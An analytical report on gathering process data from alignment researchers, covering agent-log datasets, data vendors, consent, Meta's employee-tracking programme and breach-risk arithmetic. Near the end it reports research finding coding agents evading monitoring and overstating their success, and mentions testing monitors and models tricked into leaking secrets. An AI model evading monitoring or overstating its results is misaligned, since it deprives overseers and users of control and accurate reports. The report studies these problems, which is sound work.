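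By January 2022, MIRI had its first acceptable partial adventure, then 266 steps long. By March 2023 it had withdrawn the $20,000 prizes for new work and was paying $10 a step, half the original rate for a full-length adventure. It stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI had also hoped the money would attract someone able to build an organisation around the dataset. According to its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), "Neither hope played out", and machine learning had moved on in the meantime. Data that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later.

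The project is poor evidence on whether such data would have worked, because MIRI never got the dataset it wanted. It is better evidence about timing. Writing 30 million words by hand is slow, and anyone who commissions data for a future model has to finish before researchers find another way to do the job.

### What the interviews did not test

The pair tested whether labs would pay a new supplier to make data, not whether they wanted an archive or a standards body. A lab that is happy with Surge might still want to reuse data another lab has paid for, or to have records of how other researchers work, which it couldn't order from a supplier of crowdworkers. An interview about current problems could easily miss such demand, since people seldom complain about lacking recordings they have never thought of using.

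Customers' willingness to pay is also the wrong test for the organisation that Bai and colleagues proposed, because they wanted to give a say to people outside AI companies, who do not buy the data. Biddulph's organisation would need researchers mainly as contributors, and the pair's prepared questions did not cover whether researchers would agree to be recorded. The shortage of skilled people could still be a problem for him, because his recordings would take up skilled researchers' time.

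The interviews do offer slight support for shared tools. Many projects needed a website where workers could do their tasks, and labs often left this to junior machine-learning staff. The next person might know different software and start again. One reader of the pair's account suggested leaving Surge or Scale to recruit workers and building good, reusable software for experiments that need people's judgements throughout. An organisation could do this without taking over any research decisions.

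### The market since 2022

The pair correctly expected human feedback to become much more important and the industry to grow quickly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Surge had passed $1 billion in annual revenue without outside investment and was said to be profitable. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* gives its revenue as $1.2 billion in 2024 and its headcount as 110 in 2025. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $1.4 billion.

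Its rival Mercor didn't exist when the pair did their interviews. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, relays a report that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. In November 2026 it raised money at a valuation of $20 billion, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, and had a network of more than five million experts, including doctors, lawyers and researchers with PhDs. The pair had thought a specialist was most likely to find a gap in highly skilled work, and in 2022 Surge reportedly had plenty of programmers but no real pool of medical experts. Commercial firms have since begun to offer this highly skilled work.

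One OpenAI researcher had told the pair that a data company for alignment would struggle to make a profit, because each project needed several full-time staff and total demand was probably small. Mercor's costs are indeed high, with about two-thirds of its revenue going to contractors and a gross margin of about 27% in 2025. Demand across the whole AI industry has turned out to be very large, but labs buy this data to make models more capable as well as safer, so the revenues don't show how much alignment researchers alone would pay. Shallow Review's *Data quality for alignment* estimates that the equivalent of only 20–50 full-time people work on improving the quality of alignment data.

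The pair also thought it plausible that big labs would bring data collection in-house, but labs have not stopped buying from outsiders. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that the estimated four terabytes of data hackers stole from Mercor in March 2026 included records of how Anthropic labels safety data. Anthropic was hiring its own data team in 2022, so it apparently still used an outside supplier for some safety work after that. In-house teams may have grown too, since a lab can design a dataset itself and buy only the labour, as OpenAI did for WebGPT.

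The theft also tests the pair's view that the field didn't need a backup supplier. They thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that the best supplier would stop serving alignment researchers, and expected the alternatives to be decent. Customers have been able to switch. Forward Future's *Surge AI preps massive 1B round* (2025) links Surge's rise to many customers leaving Scale AI, in which Meta had invested. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writes that Mercor lost its work for Meta because of the breach, but Mercor's chief executive claimed that every frontier lab had expanded its business with the company since. Lazarus suggests that labs may have had no other supplier that could work at that scale. New competitors keep appearing. Osawa, in *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*, describes a Chinese one that reached that valuation on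 $30 million of orders. But the pair had considered only the loss of a supplier, and one that stays in business can still leak its customers' methods.

They had been wary of building an organisation for some future emergency, because they couldn't tell what kind of data it would need to produce. Later changes in the market support this concern, as labs now also buy simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) tests agents on 50 simulated tax jobs with 1,789 files in total. *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026) describes a company that licenses corporate data and builds simulated offices for AI developers. A supplier set up in 2022 to collect comparisons between chatbot answers would have had to learn to make a different product within four years.

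## What is captured when individuals volunteer records, and what when a platform collects them?

Biddulph's plan depends on researchers recording themselves and handing over the recordings, and the 2022 interviews didn't cover whether researchers would do this. Two people in alignment suggested ways to make it easier, but neither suggestion seems to have led to a collection. There is better evidence from programmers, many of whom now work with AI agents that log every step. Researchers have gathered those logs both from volunteers and directly from a platform.

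### Two plans for recording alignment researchers

Biddulph ended *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* by asking interested readers to comment or message him. He offered to put them in touch with each other, but doubted he was the best person to lead the project. Jacques Thibodeau, who had helped build Kirchner and colleagues' corpus, replied that recording had to be "insanely easy", because few people would set it up themselves.

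A slightly awkward recording tool can lose most of its data because each conversation can be lost at any step. As a hypothetical example, suppose that contributing a conversation takes five steps: remembering to record it, asking the other person, starting the recorder, finding the file and sending it. If a researcher completes each step 80% of the time, only $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$ of conversations reach the collection. Removing two of the steps would raise this to 51%.

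Forum user plex suggested a hackathon project that would have removed some of the work. Researchers would email audio to an address, OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper would transcribe it, and the transcript would go into the alignment corpus. plex also wanted clear instructions for a tool that captured calls automatically. *Lessons learned from EA Hackathon following EAGxBerkeley* dates the hackathon to 5 December 2022. The event's goals included building skills and meeting other software engineers, and none required anyone to keep a service running afterwards.

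Someone later offered an Android app, probably the one that *Record App to transcribe* describes. Its developers wanted people in AI safety to record their rough everyday conversations, and they prioritised ease of use because these people are busy. But users had to install Android Studio, a program for software developers, to use the app. It could record and list conversations, and the developers still planned to add ways to play them back, cut parts out and email them automatically.

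In October 2024, the source list of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* still had no category for recordings sent in by researchers. It did include YouTube, which was also the source of the audio Thibodeau had planned to transcribe. *AI Alignment YouTube Playlists* lists 582 public videos. In June 2024, Thibodeau announced in *jacquesthibs's Quick takes* that he was building a private AI assistant for alignment researchers. The tasks he listed for helpers included connecting the assistant to the dataset, Google Docs and note-taking apps, but not recording anyone at work. He also reported that someone on OpenAI's alignment team had used the dataset, which requires nothing from researchers beyond what they have already published.

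None of this shows that alignment researchers would refuse to be recorded, since they apparently never had a finished service to refuse.

### Four collections of programmers' logs

A coding agent is an AI model that can read and edit files and run commands until it finishes a task. Its log contains the programmer's requests and the agent's actions in order. In one log, a programmer asks for a change to a README file, the document that introduces a software project. The agent starts running installation commands instead, so the programmer interrupts and repeats the request word for word. The finished README would not show the installation commands, the interruption or the repeated request.

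That example comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of conversations from volunteers. The volunteers had installed Entire, a tool that saves each conversation with an agent alongside the resulting code. They had their own reason to install it, because it gives them a searchable history of which requests led to which changes. Some publish these logs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Baumann and colleagues wrote software that finds and copies them. By September 2026 they had almost 18,000 conversations from 707 repositories (project folders).

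For *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected records of agent work from GitHub without needing volunteers. GitHub can run agents on its own computers, and if a project is public, anyone can view the requests and logs. Richards and colleagues checked about 1.9 million public repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. They found agent work in 40,565 of them (2.18%) and copied it, including runs that ended in an error.

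In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) drew on their own daily use of the agents Claude Code (Anthropic) and Codex (OpenAI), with 43 developers taking part. They published the length and timing of each step but removed the text. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied Microsoft's records of 3.2 million people using GitHub Copilot in the first week of June 2026. These records never contained any text.

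| Collection | Covers | Content kept | Consent | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues | 707 repositories | Requests, answers, agents' actions, code changes | Programmers chose to log and publish their conversations | Outside researchers |
| AgentLogs, by Richards and colleagues | 40,565 repositories | Requests, agents' reasoning, actions and results | No opt-in, as the logs were already public | Anyone who credits the source |
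| TraceLab, by Zhu and colleagues | 43 developers | Lengths, timings, names of tools | Researchers used their own group's logs | Anyone |
| Microsoft's records, studied by Liu and colleagues | 3.2 million users | Lengths, timings, names of tools, success or failure | Data the product collects in normal use | Microsoft, with only totals and averages published |

Session counts for AgentLogs can't be compared directly with those for the other three collections because they define "session" differently. In AgentLogs, Richards and colleagues use "session" for one run of the agent on one request, and "task" for a group of runs that belong to the same job. In the other three collections, a session is a whole conversation, which can include many requests, so a SWE-chat session corresponds to an AgentLogs task. AgentLogs has 35 times as many sessions as SWE-chat, but only about 20 times as many conversations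 and about three times as many requests.

| Collection | Conversations | Requests | Requests per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | Almost 18,000 | 229,000 | 13 |
| AgentLogs | 363,624 | 635,886 | 1.7 |
| TraceLab | 4,265 | 39,200 | 9 |
| Microsoft's records | 13.5 million | 95.1 million | 7 |

People apparently use GitHub's own agent mostly to hand over a job and wait. Runs in AgentLogs average 46 actions, such as opening a file or running a command, compared with about nine per request in SWE-chat. AgentLogs would give a research assistant trained on it many examples of agents' work but few of people changing their minds. SWE-chat would be more useful for learning about the latter, because programmers correct or reject the agent's work, or report a fault in it, after about 46% of their requests.

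Agent logs contain much more prose than the code histories that Biddulph ranked fairly low. In SWE-chat, users ask the agent to explain existing code in 18% of requests and to write new code in 12%.

### What volunteers leave out

Entire launched publicly only in February 2026, so its users are early adopters. About 16% of the conversations in SWE-chat come from Entire's own repository, and the other 706 contributed an average of only about 21 each. The mix also changed quickly between April and September 2026, as the number of repositories rose from 205 to 707 and Claude Code's share of conversations fell from 85% to 69%. Over the same period, the share of agents' code that made it into the finished work rose from 44% to 59%. Agents may have improved, or the newer volunteers may use them differently.

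Volunteered logs also favour success. If a programmer gives up and throws away everything the agent did, the log never reaches the repository. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. An AI model had scored each conversation from 0 to 100 for success, with an average of 73.2. If a fraction $a$ of all conversations is missing and each would have scored zero, the true average is

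$$73.2 \times (1 - a)$$

The average falls to 65.9 with 10% missing and to 51.2 with 30% missing. Nobody knows the real value of $a$. The same bias would be worse in alignment process data, because one reason to collect such data is to preserve the failed attempts that papers leave out.

A second group of volunteers uses a different logging tool, SpecStory. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 14,789 of these volunteers' conversations, from 1,441 repositories, with an early version of SWE-chat. The two sets had no repositories in common. Of the combined conversations, 9,114 don't identify the agent, because early versions of SpecStory didn't record it. Recording the agent's name under a shared standard would have taken almost no effort, and adding the missing names now would be difficult.

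Tang and colleagues looked for moments when an agent failed to do what the programmer had asked or meant, but could find only those where the programmer complained in the chat. The log doesn't show when someone silently ignores an answer or fixes the code by hand. The logs can also be misread. An AI model picked out 29,896 possible failures, but a second check kept only 54% of them. In some of the rejected cases, the model had counted something as the agent's failure even though it depended on files missing from the log.

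The records also don't show what users do between requests. Liu and colleagues put the typical pause before a user's next request at about 3 minutes by one measure and 25 by another. The user might be reading the agent's work, asking a colleague about it or taking a break. Some of the most important minutes for a model meant to learn how researchers think are probably in those pauses. Running commentary of the kind Neel Nanda filmed would capture some of that thinking.

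### What a platform leaves out

A platform records a run whether or not anyone keeps the result, so AgentLogs is much less biased towards success, but its coverage is narrow in other ways. Programmers can choose other companies' agents on GitHub, but Copilot's own agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs. Richards and colleagues also had no access to private projects or to agents running on programmers' own computers, which would include much unpublished alignment research.

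Only a tiny part of what the platform's owner can see is public. Leaving aside a short spike, AgentLogs peaked at about 3,000 runs a day in April 2026, while Microsoft's sample for one week in June averaged about 13.6 million requests a day, more than 4,000 times that number. The two cover different products, so the gap doesn't measure how many programmers keep their work private.

Researchers who depend on a platform also depend on its decisions about what to log. In late November and early December 2025, GitHub seems to have briefly counted requests for code review as agent runs. These requests made up 35,080 of the 54,299 runs in that period, so anyone who didn't notice could easily have reported a sudden jump in the use of agents. Details of which AI model did the work are also missing for about a quarter of all runs.

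Microsoft's records have the broadest coverage, but they contain no text, so researchers can't use them to judge whether the work was good. Liu and colleagues found that at least one of the agent's actions failed in 9% of requests, and that these requests used up to four times as much computing. They couldn't tell what the programmer wanted or whether the agent delivered it. The records are enough for planning computer capacity, which was the study's purpose, but almost useless for training a research assistant.

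### Public logs and consent

Richards and colleagues note that GitHub's policies allow people to collect publicly available data by any method. The programmers may still not have expected their data to be copied. Somebody who asks an agent to fix a bug in a public project has technically published the request, but may think of it as an instruction to a tool.

To collect AgentLogs, Richards and colleagues used an undocumented part of GitHub's system because the documented part omitted some details. They left out users' real names, email addresses and biographies but kept their login names, and they describe no step for removing personal details from the requests. The licence lets anyone reuse the data, so other people may still have a project's logs after its programmer makes it private.

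Asking everyone for permission would have brought back the biases of volunteered data, because programmers embarrassed by a failed run would have been among the least likely to agree. Losing their logs would be a serious problem for research on how often agents fail, and the potential harm from a log about a bug in open-source software is usually small. The case for collecting logs without permission is much weaker for alignment process data, where a log might reveal an unpublished idea or a way around a model's safeguards.

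The volunteers in SWE-chat opted in to logging and publishing their conversations, but not to being included in this particular dataset. Baumann and colleagues used only projects whose licences allow redistribution, and ran software to remove personal details and passwords before release.

Zhu and colleagues published no text from their logs, although the logs came from their own group and consent would have been easier for them to obtain than for anyone else. They didn't need the text to study how efficiently computers run these agents, so they might have been willing to share more for another purpose. But they gave privacy as their reason, and their developers, who used agents for everyday research, are the most similar of the four groups to alignment researchers. An alignment organisation therefore shouldn't assume that people who are willing to share the timings of their work will also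 share the text.

### What AI companies already hold

Recording work done with coding agents is already as easy as Thibodeau wanted. Claude Code and Codex save a log of every conversation by default, with the user's requests, the agent's answers, its commands and their results. A researcher who uses either may have months of process data without having decided to collect any.

The company that runs the model also receives most of this, because an agent sends the earlier conversation, including the contents of files it has read, back to the model at every step. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, a typical step carried about 119,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of earlier material. The model's intermediate reasoning is encrypted in the user's copy, so the company may have a fuller record than the user. A researcher who runs an open model on their own machine sends none of this to an AI company.

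Whether an AI supplier keeps the data it receives, and whether it may train on that data, depends on the product, the type of account and the user's settings, and companies can change their terms. An organisation collecting agent logs would need to check the terms of each tool, and contributors should check them before discussing anything confidential with an agent. Employers can collect more than AI suppliers can. Meta, for example, has recorded its own staff at work.

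A platform company sees only the work done with its own product. Of the 43 developers in TraceLab, 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 used both. Anthropic and OpenAI would each have received only part of those 16 people's work, while the developers had logs from both products. Neither company would have received a record of what the developers said to each other in meetings.

Logs like these are already useful for alignment, despite their gaps. Baumann and colleagues list several projects that used SWE-chat within months of its first release in April 2026. One project used the conversations as examples of ordinary behaviour when testing monitors, which are systems that watch agents for dangerous actions. The research organisation Transluce found agents seriously evading monitoring in 1.9% of the conversations and overstating their success in 1.8%. AI companies could look for the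 same problems in far more conversations than outsiders can access.

An alignment organisation could start by supplying a program that finds the logs on researchers' own computers, lets each researcher remove anything private and sends the rest. This would be easier than recording meetings, and Zhu and colleagues have already published software that converts logs from both agents to a common format. Unlike Entire, the program would have to keep abandoned conversations as well as successful ones.

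Getting the same material from the companies would be harder. Liu and colleagues planned to release cleaned-up records "soon", but the data they analysed contained no requests, answers or code, so the release couldn't include what a research assistant would need to learn from.

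## Where should the records be kept, and what can go wrong there?

A program that finds the agent logs on researchers' computers can leave them there or send them to a central store. Researchers face the same choice with recordings of screens and meetings, which reveal more and take up far more space. Biddulph, who proposed recording alignment researchers, also raised most of the objections to a central store.

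### Biddulph's objections

He worried that a collection programme would make it easier for a hacker or an inside leaker to seriously harm researchers and their employers. Some of the material would be dangerous as well as private. For example, a method for understanding what happens inside a model might also help people build more powerful models.

A model trained on the recordings could also leak sensitive information. Biddulph imagined a public research adviser that a user could trick into explaining Anthropic's secret research or revealing a researcher's social security number. Someone might also test arguments on a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky to find one that would persuade the real one. Biddulph was less concerned about AIs doing research if they couldn't post to the internet and reported only to a few trusted people.

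His last worry was that if colleagues or employers came to expect recording, people might see the field as a place of constant surveillance and stay away. He wanted clear storage rules and access limited to a few people, which fits his suggestion that contributors might keep their own recordings and control their release.

When contributors store their own data, they can refuse uses they dislike, and a thief who breaks into one computer gets only one person's recordings. Storing data this way does not limit what a model can reveal once it has been trained on recordings that contributors chose to release. It also does not prevent social pressure, since a manager can expect staff to record themselves wherever the files are stored.

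### Simulating a recorded person

Researchers can already do a limited version of the simulation Biddulph feared. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) simulates a programmer from a single recorded conversation with a coding agent. AI models infer what the programmer wanted, what made them accept or reject the agent's work, and what prompted each request. A separate profile describes the programmer's writing style, including the length, punctuation and formality of their messages. The simulator then replies to a different agent in the programmer's place, so people can find out which agent suits their work.

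Sixteen users of coding agents tried this with their own conversations. Thirteen agreed that the simulator worded messages as they would, and 13 agreed that it made requests and reacted as they would. They were less positive about individual replies, rating 49% as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five found their simulated selves too formal or wordy.

This is still a long way from rehearsing an argument with Yudkowsky. A manipulator wants to know how somebody would react to an argument they have never heard, but Kim and colleagues' simulator leaves out anything the recorded person gave no sign of caring about. However, the simulator needs only one conversation, and an archive might hold years of a researcher's meetings and messages. Kim and colleagues warn that others could use such simulators to imitate people without their knowledge or consent. Removing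 names from the recordings wouldn't prevent this, because the imitation relies on how a person writes and makes decisions.

### What storage and checking cost

Suppose 100 researchers each record their screens for 1,500 hours a year. At one megabit per second, a modest quality, an hour of video takes up 0.45 GB. Together they produce

$$100 \times 1{,}500 \times 0.45\ \text{GB} = 67{,}500\ \text{GB} = 67.5\ \text{TB}$$

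Text takes up much less space. The logs that Richards and colleagues copied from GitHub total 63 GB for 635,886 agent runs, or about 100 KB per run. At that size, 100,000 runs need about 10 GB.

Amazon's list price for standard cloud storage has been about $0.023 per gigabyte per month for years. To estimate the cost of checking, we assume that reviewers earn $30 an hour and watch a tenth of the 150,000 hours of video at normal speed.

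| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the screen recordings for a year | 67.5 TB | $18,630 |
| Storing the agent logs for a year | 10 GB | $2.76 |
| Watching a tenth of the recordings once | 15,000 hours | $450,000 |

Checking costs about 24 times as much as a year's storage. Reviewers' pay would exceed the year's storage bill after they had watched about 620 hours of recordings, or 0.4% of the total. Even keeping the recordings for ten years, with a backup copy, would cost less than checking them, at about $373,000.

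The $30 hourly rate is probably too low, because few people can recognise a dangerous research finding. At $100 an hour, the review would cost $1.5 million. Reviewers could work faster by reading transcripts, but even at ten times the speed and $30 an hour, the review would cost $45,000. Checking a sample also leaves 135,000 hours unwatched. Reviewers could use the sample to estimate how many recordings contain a password, but they would miss the passwords in the recordings they didn't check.

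AI could change this result. If a model screened the same 15,000 hours and sent only 2% of them to a person, the human review would cost $9,000, which is less than the cost of a year's storage. That leaves out the cost of running the model and the harm from anything it misses. The organisation would also have to run the model on its own machines to avoid sending unscreened private recordings to another company.

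Each researcher's share of the video is 675 GB a year, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, so disk space gives little reason to prefer either arrangement.

### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Meta built a central store of this kind in 2026 to train AI agents to use computers. Much of what the public knows about it comes from journalists who saw internal documents or spoke to staff. Meta has publicly confirmed the programme's purpose, the security investigation and the suspension.

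Roytburg (2026) reports in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that Meta told staff in an April 2026 memo, seen by Reuters, about software that would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on US employees’ work computers. A Meta spokesperson told Roytburg that agents needed real examples of people using computers. The company also said it had safeguards for sensitive content and would not use the data for anything else.

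Meta called the programme the Model Capability Initiative. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes internal screenshots in which an employee asked whether they could opt out, and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that they could not on a work laptop. The software could also observe Gmail, so Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email at work.

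Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the programme at a staff meeting in May. In leaked audio, he said that AI models learn from watching "really smart people" and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. Biddulph also wanted to record skilled people, but as volunteers.

#### What the software collected

Meta had given examples such as dropdown menus, but the software collected far more. In May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported from internal documents that it drew on more than 200 apps and websites and would capture data from outside the United States. Ticong (2026) explains in *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed* that the software could pick up emails and direct messages sent to American staff, including those from colleagues abroad. European staff could therefore appear in the data even though,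 according to Platformer, European law kept Meta from installing the software on their machines.

One employee concluded that the software also collected code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted, and that Meta stored this material unencrypted. NewsX reports that other employees replicated her analysis. She thought the data could support "a complete behavioral model" of how an office worker does their job. Her post about the analysis later disappeared.

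#### The petition and the pauses

*Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that staff put up flyers in at least five US offices on 12 May, asking colleagues to sign a petition against the programme. More than 1,600 people had signed by mid-June, and the total later passed 1,800. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* states that when employees asked about privacy reviews, nobody gave them a completed one. Bosworth had told staff that the project had completed a review. The petition also warns of possible breaches.

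heise online's *After protests* reports that some people resisted on their own by repeatedly ignoring the consent prompt or finding device settings that disabled the software. An alignment organisation that pressured its contributors could expect similar gaps in its data, and it might not know why they were there.

In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, and let those who handled sensitive material or had poor connections apply for a full exemption. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* describes the memo, seen by Reuters, that announced these changes. Staff had also complained that the software drained their batteries and used up their home internet allowance. According to heise online, Meta also promised in the memo to use summaries of activity in place of the exact words people typed, and said that only a few engineers could see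 the raw data.

#### The exposure

The access controls failed that same month. Stephane Kasriel, a Meta vice president, said the company discovered the problem on 18 June and dealt with it within four hours, but Ticong reports that this first fix did not hold. On 22 June, an engineer warned colleagues that anyone in the company could still open the data. The warning covered 45,000 database tables, including full prompts, private conversations and performance data, according to documents described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. DIGIT reports that Zuckerberg had earlier told staff that content was "stripped out as much as is possible".

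Quartz, citing one employee's account, lists tax and medical records among the exposed material. Ticong is more cautious, reporting that the employee had opened such records on a work computer but that nobody has confirmed the exposed tables contained them. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Bosworth told staff that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review.

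Meta paused the programme that Monday and told a reporter before its own staff, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Kasriel said the programme would restart only when Meta was confident in its data protection. Outlook Business (2026) reports that he also said the company already had enough data to assess the tool's long-term value.

The latest report on the programme's status, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (September 2026), draws on Business Insider and describes the programme as suspended but not cancelled, and optional if it returns. At that point Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any model on them, so outsiders know almost nothing about the benefits of this collection, although they know a good deal about the harm.

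#### What carries over to alignment

Meta's programme was compulsory, and the company was also cutting about 8,000 jobs, so it is weak evidence of how many alignment researchers would volunteer. Many of Meta's staff feared that they were training their own replacements. Alignment researchers may feel differently about automating their work, which is what Biddulph wanted the data for.

Meta's experience is better evidence about storage. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) points out that a permissions mistake, not an outside attacker, made the data visible. Meta had reviewed the programme's privacy and had a very large company's security staff, yet it still failed to restrict access to the data. A small alignment organisation would have far fewer employees who could see the data by accident, but it would also have fewer people to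 notice the mistake. A leak within the field could still do harm, because a speaker's next employer or funder might read their private conversation.

### One large breach or many small ones

Suppose $N$ researchers each keep their own recordings, every store has the same chance $p$ of a breach in a year, and a breach costs each person affected an amount $L$. With separate stores, the expected loss is $N$ separate losses of $pL$. A central store has one chance $p$ of losing $NL$. The totals are equal:

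$$N \times (pL) = p \times (NL)$$

Let $N$ be 100, $p$ 2% and $L$ $10,000. The expected loss is $20,000 a year either way, but the years look very different, assuming that breaches of separate stores are independent of each other:

| | 100 separate stores | One central store |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people exposed per year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 87% | 2% |
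| Chance that more than ten people are exposed in a year | Under 1 in 100,000 | 2% |
| Loss when one store is breached | $10,000 | $1 million |

Separate storage produces small leaks nearly every year, while a central store probably goes decades without one and then exposes everybody. Even if the average loss is the same, the large leak may be worse because it could destroy the trust the organisation depends on and end the project. The records may also do more harm together, because a thief with everyone's messages can see both sides of each conversation and work out who an unnamed colleague is.

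In practice, the chance of a breach will differ between a central store and a researcher's laptop. A central store is a more attractive target because one break-in yields 100 people's recordings. But an organisation can afford better protection than a single researcher can. It can employ a security specialist, record who opens each file and install updates promptly.

If attackers try $a$ times as often and each attempt is $d$ times less likely to succeed, the central store's chance of a breach is roughly

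$$q \approx p \times \frac{a}{d}$$

If the central store faces ten times as many attempts but its defences are 20 times better, $q$ is 1%, half the risk of a separate store. If its defences are only five times better, $q$ is 4%. Nobody seems to have measured either ratio for alignment researchers. We can't work them out from news reports, which cover a breach at Meta but usually not the theft of one researcher's laptop.

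The number of copies also affects the risk of a leak. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of leaking in a year, and four people each keep a recording of the same meeting, the chance that at least one leaks is $1 - 0.98^4 \approx 7.8\%$, compared with 2% for a single central copy. This favours a central store for dangerous findings, where one leak can do the damage. But contributors who upload a recording and also keep the original raise their risk to about 4%, because it can then leak from two places. A central store reduces their risk only if they delete the original or the organisation redacts its own copy.

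Separate stores are not fully independent either. If all 100 researchers use the same recording program, a flaw in it could expose every one of them, so even an organisation that supplies only tools needs good security.

### Redaction on the contributor's own machine

An organisation can reduce the damage from a breach by never receiving the most sensitive material. A program on the contributor's computer replaces passwords, names and other personal details in the logs with labels. "Maria" becomes "Person 1" throughout, so a reader can still follow who said what. The contributor then checks the result, removes anything else they want to keep private, and sends the rest.

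Kim and colleagues used a version of this. Their software replaced passwords and identifying details on participants' own computers and uploaded only the parts of each conversation that the study needed. Participants knew that the companies running the AI models would also receive the conversations. Afterwards, the researchers deleted the uploaded conversations and the simulators built from them, and released none of the material. An archive can redact in the same way, but it can't delete everything after one study because its purpose is to keep data for later use.

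Software can do much of the searching. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a publicly downloadable model that finds and removes personal details, as Platformer notes. A contributor can run a model like this on their own machine, so the text doesn't have to leave it. The model will still miss things. If it caught 99% of 10,000 passwords and personal details, 100 would remain.

Checking recordings also takes contributors' time. Each of the 100 researchers would spend 150 hours a year checking a tenth of their own recordings at normal speed. The total is the same 15,000 hours as before, but those hours now come from skilled researchers, who are in short supply in the field. Text logs would take far less time to check, which is a good reason to begin with them.

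The person checking a record may also have less to lose from a mistake than others do. Roytburg relays a report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real documents from previous jobs after removing confidential material. A mistake could hurt a former employer more than the contractor. A researcher redacting the record of a meeting may not know which remarks a colleague considers private. Redaction also can't make an unpublished idea safe to share, because the idea is often the reason for keeping the record.

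### Federated storage

With federated storage, the recordings stay with the people who made them, and only a description goes into a shared catalogue. An entry might read "40 hours of screen recordings, interpretability experiments, March 2026, available to non-profit researchers". Someone who wants the data searches the catalogue and sends a request. The contributor accepts or refuses it, either case by case or through a rule set in advance. If it is accepted, the contributor's machine sends a copy.

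This comes closest to Biddulph's suggestion, and a breach of the catalogue exposes no recordings. But an entry for a meeting between two named researchers still reveals that they are working together, so contributors may need to keep some descriptions vague.

The contributors take on most of the work. Each has to keep a machine running, make backups and install security updates. They also have to answer requests for data, and scientists who promise data on request often fail to do this. If ten teams each ask 100 researchers for their recordings, the researchers have to make 1,000 decisions, which takes 500 hours at half an hour each. Standing rules would save most of that time, but somebody has to write rules that contributors trust.

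The European network ELIXIR relies on research institutes, which can employ people to run its sites. Alignment organisations could likewise run stores for their staff, so perhaps a few dozen groups would run them instead of hundreds of individuals. But each employer would hold recordings of its own employees, which is how Meta's trouble began. The Next Web notes that European data-protection rules treat employees' consent as doubtful because employers have power over them. Independent researchers would still need somewhere else to put their data.

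Federated storage gives contributors control over the first release of their records, but much less over what happens to a copy afterwards. Once a contributor has sent a copy, the recipient can lose it too.

### Graded access

Some recordings lose most of their value when redacted. Databrary, a video library for behavioural scientists based at New York University, holds many recordings of this kind, such as videos of infants learning to walk. Blurring a child's face would hide the expressions that researchers want to study, so Databrary controls who can watch the videos.

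A researcher who wants access must register, and their institution must sign an agreement accepting responsibility for how they use the library. The people in a video, or their parents if they are children, choose how widely the team that filmed it may share it. They can keep it within that team, open it to all authorised researchers, with or without permission to show excerpts in lectures, or make it public.

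An alignment organisation could adapt these levels by publishing fully redacted agent logs, letting approved researchers see meeting transcripts, and restricting recordings with dangerous findings to a few named people. Databrary shows that a central library can hold identifiable videos of people without opening them to everyone. It is weaker evidence that a library can protect secret research, because competitors have little to gain from videos of young children.

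The organisation would need staff to check applicants, record the level of every file and remove people's access when they change jobs. Requiring an institution's signature would also exclude independent researchers, unless another organisation vouched for them. Records of meetings would often be restricted, because a wider release would need every participant's agreement. If each of four participants is 80% likely to agree, and they decide independently, all four agree only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time.

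Every approved user who can download files adds to the risk of a leak. If each of 100 users has a 0.1% chance of leaking a copy in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. The organisation has to balance this risk against the need to let people use the collection, which is why it was built.

### Analysis where the data sits

The organisation can avoid handing out copies of the recordings by running researchers' programs itself. A researcher writes a program and tests it on invented records in the same format. The organisation runs the program on the real recordings, checks the output and sends back only the results. With federated storage, each site can run the program on its own data and return a total, so nobody needs to gather the recordings in one place.

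Microsoft's researchers studied GitHub Copilot from inside the company and published only totals and averages. With a similar arrangement, an outside team could find out how often researchers abandon an experiment, for example, without watching anyone do it.

Someone has to provide the computers, support the visiting researchers and check the results they take out. A table of averages takes minutes to check, but a long list of quotations could take days. An average over a small group can also expose individual data. If it covers only two people, either can work out the other's number, so the organisation would have to refuse some requests that look harmless. Researchers also find it harder to notice unexpected patterns in data they can't read.

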